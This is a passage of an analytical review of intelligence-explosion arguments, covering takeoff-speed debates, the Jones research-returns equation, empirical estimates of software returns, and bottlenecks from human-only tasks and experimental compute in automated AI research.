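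In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) model AI progress on the assumption that doubling the computing power for AI researchers doubles the research effort. A commenter on the paper objected that two copies of one system are not like two researchers with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked him to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that hires real people has to hire less and less talented ones as it grows. The commenter accepted that a few copies would help, but thought a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots. The benefit of copying talent and the drawback of shared blind spots are both plausible, and a thought experiment cannot determine which is larger.

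### Whether the conclusion needs more evidence

Thorstad's main objection is about the burden of proof. He attacks the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks this hypothesis has a low prior probability and so needs strong evidence, and he finds the published arguments for it weak. He compares the predicted growth to world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

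He gives four reasons to expect AI to slow down too: good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. For the last, he cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips also grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

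The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because progress that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another, as with the chess ratings described earlier. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a better measure and show that it matters for designing AI. One reasonable measure is how much AI research a system can do, expressed as the number of human researchers who could do the same work, since the feedback loop depends on that research.

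Diminishing returns do not settle the matter either. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper pointed out that growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes one and a half times as much research as the last, but doubles the research that AI can do in a month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. A defender of the paper agreed that diminishing returns are not decisive, but called them one of several reasons for doubt that a strong positive argument would have to overcome.

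Another commenter reasonably asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would be convincing. Since Thorstad wrote, METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI assistance. This is direct evidence that the loop operates, but it does not show that the loop will keep accelerating across several orders of magnitude, which is the claim Thorstad disputes.

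*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is more sceptical, calling the explosion a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in sixty years of effort. Nobody has observed one since. But for most of those sixty years no machine could do AI research, so the absence of an explosion then is poor evidence about systems that can. The paper also reports that experiments in self-improvement gave modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. It quotes a judgement that humans control the relevant choices at every stage of training, but this objection is weaker now that AI systems write most of the new code at the companies developing them.

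Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond to Thorstad and other critics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. For the strong version, they cite measurements of progress in machine learning and model the conditions for rapid growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, takes a similar position, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but large changes over a short time are credible. Separating the two versions seems the right response to Thorstad, because an acceleration that produced five years of progress in six months and then faded would not meet his definition but would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense most current authors care about.

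### One project or a whole economy

Even people who accept the argument disagree about where the growth would happen. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of everyone else once its system could improve itself. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the progression from mechanical gears to steam engines to railways, in which many people built on one another's work over many decades.

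The dispute is largely about how easily others can copy or buy an improvement. If progress consists of many small innovations that spread through trade, publication and people changing jobs, no project gets far ahead. But a small lead can grow if a project keeps its best improvements secret and uses them directly in its own research.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defends a gradual view. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the economy. Under his test, which AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff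 at about 30%.

"Slow" is a misleading word here, because doubling in four years means average growth of 19% a year, and Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff that lasted decades or centuries. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do everything people do and its output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at 1, total output doubles from 2 to 4 in the year that AI output grows from 1 to 3. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was only 1/81, so total output was about 1.01 and almost doubled over those four years. Any ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow. Yet total output grows by about 2% in the first year, then 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

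If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing an eighth as much as people. Even with human output growing at an ordinary 3% a year, world output would have risen by about a quarter in the preceding four years. That is far short of a doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast. The result of the test therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI output grows while it is still a small part of the economy.

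Events up to 2026 have mostly favoured Hanson and Christiano in the dispute over location. Several companies in the United States and China build capable systems, and none has left the others far behind. Progress has come from many experiments, better data and very large investments rather than from a small team with one decisive insight, and weaker systems have been on sale at every stage. Yudkowsky has himself written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had suggested to Hanson, at a time when no system was redesigning itself.

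Other developments fit Yudkowsky's view better. One general training method has produced models that can write code, answer medical questions and do mathematics, whereas a more piecemeal process might have needed a separate invention for each. AI research is also concentrated in a few companies, which now use their own models to do much of it. Each therefore has the private feedback loop he described, though so far several companies have one at the same time.

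Christiano's expectation about the economy remains untested. World output is growing at around 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double at that rate, so neither of the intervals in his test has begun. Slow growth today does not favor either side, because Yudkowsky has said he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, while Christiano expects a boom only once AI is much more powerful than it is now.

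## When gains in AI compound: research effort against harder ideas

Cunningham and colleagues point out in reply to Good that full automation would not be enough by itself to set off an intelligence explosion. It would make research effort grow along with the technology, but ideas may also get harder to find, and progress accelerates only if the growth in effort outweighs the added difficulty.

Economists compare these two effects with an equation that Charles I. Jones published in 1995. He wrote it to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to single technologies:

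rate of improvement = (research effort)^λ × (current level)^(1 − β)

In symbols, dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β), where ^ means "to the power of". *A* is the level of the technology, such as the algorithmic efficiency of AI. *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and dA/dt is how much *A* rises per month or year. The full equation also has a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%. Economists usually expect a value below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. They call this "stepping on toes".

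The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances, so a higher β means that growth slows faster. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, so percentage growth falls as the level of technology rises.

Dividing the equation by *A* gives the growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. When people do the research, *E* does not depend on *A*, so for any β above 0 growth fades unless the research workforce keeps growing. Growth holds steady when E^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, which requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of the technology. The technology then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. That ratio is *r*, the returns to research, so economists can estimate *r* from the historical growth rates of effort and technology.

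If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient to run lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is therefore proportional to the software level, or E = kA, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives k^λ × A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, meaning *r* > 1, the growth rate rises with *A* and progress accelerates. Growth is exponential if the two are equal and fades if λ is smaller.

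Full automation makes research effort proportional to the software level, but it does not change λ or β. Whether a fully automated laboratory would speed up or slow down therefore depends on those two values, which have to be estimated from evidence. While people still do part of the work, effort usually rises more slowly than the software level, so the condition for speeding up is harder to meet.

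### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. In every case, effort rose substantially while the productivity of each researcher fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. As mentioned earlier, the research needed to sustain it increased eighteenfold.

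People often cite the chip figure as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it is consistent with a high *r*. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold increase in effort is only a little over four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which puts *r* near 5. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to chip density, it would have far outpaced the rising difficulty. Chips did not supply the researchers, so progress held steady instead of accelerating. (The figure of 5 is somewhat generous, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort from research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.)

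Estimates of *r* are much lower for the American economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, report that productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors used a more careful method and got 0.32. With *r* that low, automated research would slow down quickly.

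Even this result is uncertain. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to the same data, they got an *r* of about 0.25, but they could not rule out, at the usual statistical threshold, that the measured research had no effect on productivity. Research and productivity both rose fairly smoothly over the period, as did many other things, so the belief that more researchers caused the growth has to rest partly on other grounds.

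The general finding that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above 0, but not that it is above λ. The figures 0.3 and 5 are too far apart for either to be used for AI.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and his co-authors, who worked at Epoch AI, also estimated *r* for four kinds of software. Two are branches of AI: computer vision, and reinforcement learning, where progress was measured by how little experience a program needs. The others are SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints. For each field, they took a single average rate of improvement from earlier studies and counted the authors who published in it.

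| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Fast progress does not imply a high *r*. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers but got fewer doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort. The growth rates behind these estimates imply that the number of people publishing on computer vision nearly doubled every year, while the number working on SAT solvers grew by about 9% a year.

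The same authors had far better data for Stockfish, a free chess program that many people have improved since 2013. They had 255 measurements of its strength, which they converted into efficiency, and a daily count of its developers' tests. With these data they could show that effort affected progress, and they estimated *r* at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below 1, but not by enough to rule out 1 or slightly more. They measured effort by counting tests, which use computing power, so the result may not apply to a workforce of AI researchers.

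Stockfish also shows that dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research effort can give a misleading *r*. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. The method works only once growth has settled into a steady pace. If developers held their effort constant, improvements would still arrive for a while, and dividing by zero growth in effort would make *r* infinite.

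In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that returns to software research might well be high enough for progress to accelerate. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), this argument draws heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so it is not an independent measurement of those returns.

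Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, applied the same method to vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, the kind of AI most relevant to the question. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, span the threshold.

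They also estimated *r* from the growth of OpenAI's compute and staff instead of counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. The calculation gives compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.59 times a year and the combined inputs about 1.66 times, so *r* is about 0.96. Cunningham and his co-authors use similar growth rates and settle on an *r* of 1.

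Davidson and Houlden adjust the historical estimates for limits on experimental compute and for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first, at about 60%. The adjustments involve a good deal of guesswork. Still, 60% is a better summary of the evidence than any of the central estimates, because almost all the software estimates come from one small group of researchers and a handful of data points, and the two with the most detailed inputs, for Stockfish and OpenAI, are slightly below 1.

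### Ten times the pace in 17 months

To work out what an *r* above 1 would mean, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The growth rate then rises in proportion to A^0.39. Each time software doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long (1/1.31).

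In the calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency. That equals the roughly sixfold yearly gain that Epoch AI found. The calculation therefore starts at today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over the research.

For the pace to become ten times faster, the growth rate has to rise by 31% about 8.5 times over. Chan and his co-authors round this up to nine doublings and add up the shrinking intervals:

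4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks. For comparison, the table includes a calculation that uses the Stockfish estimates, λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476. With those values, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software level | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
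| Second | 3.4 months | 4.8 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 5.1 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 7.2 months |
| Total for nine | 17 months | 52 months |

If every doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take a little over 40 months. In both columns the software ends up 512 times better than it started. By then, its growth in the first column is more than ten times as fast as at the beginning, while in the second it has slowed gently, to about 60% of its starting rate. A laboratory with an *r* of 0.82 would not have an explosion, but it would make steady and valuable progress for years without human researchers or extra chips, if nothing else held it back.

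In the first column, *r* stays at 1.39 throughout. If it never fell, the intervals would add up to 19 months, by which time the software would be infinitely good, so *r* must fall at some point. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* drops by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero when the software can improve no further.

### A lambda above 1

The value of 1.40 for λ is hard to accept because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make improvements arrive 2.6 times as fast. That might happen in a tiny field where a few more people allow everyone to specialise, but it contradicts the usual reading of λ, in which researchers get in one another's way. Erdil and colleagues cite Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves's analysis of many earlier studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1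 unrealistic.

They blame the data, because when effort and technology both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the historical record but learn almost nothing about either one separately. If both double every year, for example, λ and β could both be 0.5, 1 or 3, and each pair would fit the history perfectly. In the American productivity data, the two series move together so closely that 67 yearly figures are about as useful as three for separating the exponents. For computer vision, Erdil and his co-authors could say only that λ probably lies between 0.29 and 6.02. With so little information, a central value such as 1.40 depends heavily on the range of values the researchers considered plausible before they looked at the data.

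Ho and Whitfill hope that *r*, the ratio of λ to β, is reliable even if the separate estimates of λ and β are not. That is a reasonable defence on the question of whether progress would accelerate, which depends only on the ratio. But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, then β is 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. If λ is 0.7, it takes 32 months. So even if the estimate of *r* is right, the explosion could take nearly twice as long as 17 months.

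### Weaknesses in the data

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models commonly use "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. This idea owes a great deal to work in computer vision, so counting only people who write papers on language would miss the researchers who developed it. Author counts also underrepresent many of the people who train models at AI companies.

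Leaving some researchers out of the count doesn't distort *r* if their numbers grow at the same rate as those of the researchers counted, because *r* depends on growth. But academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so adding academics to the OpenAI calculation would lower the measured growth of effort and raise *r*. Counts for a new field can also understate *r*, since a narrow definition often shows much faster growth than a broad one. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because researchers move into fields that already look promising.

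The growth of computing power is a more serious problem for the case that *r* is above 1. All the estimates for modern AI come from years when compute grew very quickly, and some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and his co-authors cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Measured in doublings per year, the slower rate is less than half the faster one.

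Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If both are at 100, capability is 10,000. Automated researchers might then raise algorithmic quality to 1,000, but with compute still at 100, capability would stay at 10,000. Historical data from a period when both were growing would not reveal this limit. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, that developers looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, developers might look for and find different algorithms.

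The estimates also don't fully separate the work of researchers from the compute they use in experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under a simple assumption about how the two combine, holding experimental compute fixed would cut all their values of *r* by two-thirds, to below 1.

Other omissions make *r* look too low. Most estimates cover pretraining and leave out gains from post-training and tool-use software. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from about threefold for pretraining to tenfold for the whole process. In the OpenAI calculation, replacing the threefold figure with the tenfold one raises *r* from 0.96 to 2.0, so this one uncertain input can change the model's prediction from a gradual slowdown to an explosion. The tenfold figure is arguably the right one to use, because the staff and compute counted in the calculation went into every stage of development.

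Even with a perfect measure of efficiency, we might not know how much research AI can do. The condition *r* > 1 assumes that doubling *A* doubles research effort. That is true of inference efficiency, which is how little compute a finished model needs to run. The existing estimates use training efficiency, which gives a company a more capable model for the same compute, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, progress accelerates only if each doubling of training efficiency adds at least 65% to effective research effort. The increase could easily be larger because the AI researchers would be better, but it could also be smaller because a doubling may make a model only slightly more intelligent.

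The equation may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it where effort and results grow by a few percent a year, while an automated laboratory might multiply its workforce many times in a year or two. The equation sets no limit on how many people can usefully work in parallel, which implies that a large enough team could finish any amount of research almost at once. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries have to come in sequence. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of the technology limits how much extra effort can achieve. This version is more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

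Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and call for experiments. One would randomly assign compute budgets to research teams and compare how many useful algorithms each team finds. Others would check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much past progress came from better data. Tests at the largest scale would need as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could run them.

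## What could slow automated AI research: human tasks, computing power and data

The calculations in which an *r* above 1 leads to an explosion assume a laboratory where AI does all the research and nothing else runs short. No such laboratory exists yet. People still do part of the work, experiments use scarce chips, and models learn from data that somebody has to supply. A shortage of people, chips or data could stop progress from speeding up, even if ideas did not get harder to find too quickly.

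### Tasks that only people can do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) writes that how much AI speeds up a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this kind of model to AI research itself. In Tadepalli's model, research requires many different tasks. People can do all of them but AI can do only some, and the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed.

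In this model, "capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that also counts as efficiency. Simpler models add up all research effort into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he keeps capability and efficiency separate.

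The table shows the total research output his formula implies, as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone. AI labour is the number of human researchers the AI systems are equivalent to on the tasks they can do. The figures use his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output.

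| AI labour compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | about 134,000 |

In the 50% column, output levels off just below six times the starting level, however much AI labour the company adds, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. In the top row, output stays at 2 however many tasks AI can do, because the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and has no more workers than before.

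An explosion therefore has two conditions. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the AI labour that the chips supply must more than double. So must the ceiling set by human-only tasks, which is the bottom row of the table. With λ and β as before, and σ for the elasticity of substitution:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the technology improves by 1%, AI labour per chip rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ%. Progress eventually depends on whichever of η and μ is lower. In this model AI never does quite all the research, but an explosion is still possible if the human-only share shrinks fast enough.

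Nobody publishes the human share, so Tadepalli infers its decline from time horizons. He assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. The horizons METR measures have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Software progress alone would then cut the human share by a little over two-thirds each year. This gives an estimate of 3.45 for capability returns, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

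He combined four estimates of efficiency gains into one of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency returns are 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49%, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

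Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth produced one.

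The four estimates of efficiency progress differ widely. The one closest to the quantity used in the model tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After the effect of cheaper hardware is removed, it shows a 3.2-fold gain a year, which would alone imply efficiency returns of 1.36. The lowest estimate, about 9% a year, counts only algorithmic gains that do not depend on scale, and would imply returns of 0.10. Including experimental compute alongside staff as a research input in the denominator lowers the central figure for returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

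The capability estimate has more room for error before it falls below 1. It would still be about 1.35 if tasks could not substitute for one another at all. But it relies on just 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, with the longest taking 18.5 hours, and it assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Choosing a research direction might take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond a system that can program for a week. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of this kind of "taste" as one reason people might remain a bottleneck. There is some evidence that the gap is not permanent. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But they also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people could finish in hours or days.

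### One-time gains from AI agents

AI agents could also do useful research without making later research any faster. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly and at high cost. A robot picks faster and more cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

Suppose 60 of 100 apples are within the robot's reach and it picks half of those remaining each day. It gets 30 on the first day, 15 on the second and seven or eight on the third, and it never leaves fewer than 40 on the tree. The formula is:

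apples remaining = h × e^(−robot effort − human effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

Here *h* is the share within the robot's reach, *e* is about 2.718, and effort is adjusted for each worker's speed. Robot effort appears only in the first term, so a second robot adds little. Once the low apples are nearly gone, people go back to picking at the same percentage rate as before. Each new generation of AI therefore brings a jump in progress, rather than the permanently faster pace found in most models of automated research.

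Evidence from early 2026 fits this picture fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, saved 21%. AI contributed two patches that saved about 1% each, by using faster library code and by combining two operations on the chip.

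Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's work on such problems in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of skilled labour. Agents have become more capable since then. By September, Chan and colleagues report, AI systems working on their own had beaten human experts on a research problem in AI safety. One-time jumps can also add up to an acceleration if new models arrive often and each can find more improvements than the last. In Cunningham and Shetty's version of the condition, each doubling of an agent's time horizon must improve its research enough to more than double the horizon of the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements are left to find. Their model assumes AI labour is plentiful, so it leaves out the efficiency condition, which Tadepalli considers more restrictive.

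AI companies could test both accounts. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals. Publishing the individual ratings every few months would show how quickly the human share is shrinking. To find out how much the human tasks slow the rest, a company could choose projects at random, withhold AI from one stage and measure the delay. To test the apple-picking model, it could let one generation of AI improve an algorithm until the gains run out, then give the result to the next generation with no human work in between. Gains that grew over several generations would be strong evidence against a bottleneck in human labour.

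### Computing power for experiments

Even an AI system that could do every research task would have to test its ideas to find out which ones work, and testing uses chips. If people or AI systems can replace some tests with more careful thought, a fixed stock of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their tests.

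Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, suggests that how far intelligence can reduce the need for tests depends on how closely a design's quality is related to that of similar designs. If there were no relation, even a clever researcher could find better designs only by running more tests. If good designs follow a pattern, the researcher can learn it from a few tests and skip the rest. AI research has some pattern, since developers already predict the performance of large models from small ones.

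*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far labour can replace compute. It uses 27 yearly observations of individual companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

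That calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But as the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of experiments near the size of a leading model instead of raw compute. Computing got cheaper, but these experiments grew so much that the price of each one rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that they could not do without it. The new estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

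The two answers lead to very different predictions. Suppose compute and labour start with equal weight and a company gets ten times as much research labour with no more chips. Its effective research effort rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if the elasticity is zero. For any elasticity below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

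The pessimistic estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they are comparing. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the estimate, mentioned earlier, that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The optimistic estimate relies less heavily on the same assumed figures. Neither estimate is strong enough to change anyone's view much.

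More efficient algorithms would not remove the computing bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments to full-scale training could remove it, because a laboratory that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. If AI researchers steadily improved at this, the shortage of chips would matter less with each generation. Chan and colleagues consider such improvement plausible but say the evidence is not yet conclusive.

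### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Small experiments are least informative about algorithms that help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

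Two of the innovations that gain most from scale are the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Developers of small models got much less from these advances than the leading companies did. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute would make such algorithms less valuable and harder to discover.

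These results strengthen the earlier doubts about historical estimates of *r*, but they give less reason to expect algorithmic progress to stop in an explosion. Chips would stay at the level of the late 2020s, where scale-dependent algorithms already work well. New algorithms would miss the extra benefit they normally gain after their discovery as training runs grow.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this loss is probably small, because companies measure progress over months or a year, too short a time for compute to grow very much. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect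 of scale, the company runs the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, so the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

Going from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the number of doublings, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9. In Davidson's illustration, the correction is much smaller than the 11-year figures suggest, but large enough to change the answer when *r* is close to 1. The real correction could be larger or smaller, and companies could measure it by running his test on their own models.

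In December 2026, Anthropic released figures that seem to show algorithms mattering more than compute. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. The operation counts include post-training, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

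Kaplan's account is good evidence that models can improve quickly even if training runs stop growing, which weakens the case for training compute as a bottleneck. It is much weaker evidence about experimental compute, because the figure for a finished model leaves out the experiments that produced its algorithms. If Anthropic divided its compute as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, final training runs would account for only about a tenth of its research and development compute. A company could then keep its training runs the same size for years while enormously increasing the compute it uses for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

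Experimental compute may also explain part of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, 80% of which METR attributed to AI assistance. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the share falls below 50%. Tadepalli reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

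software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

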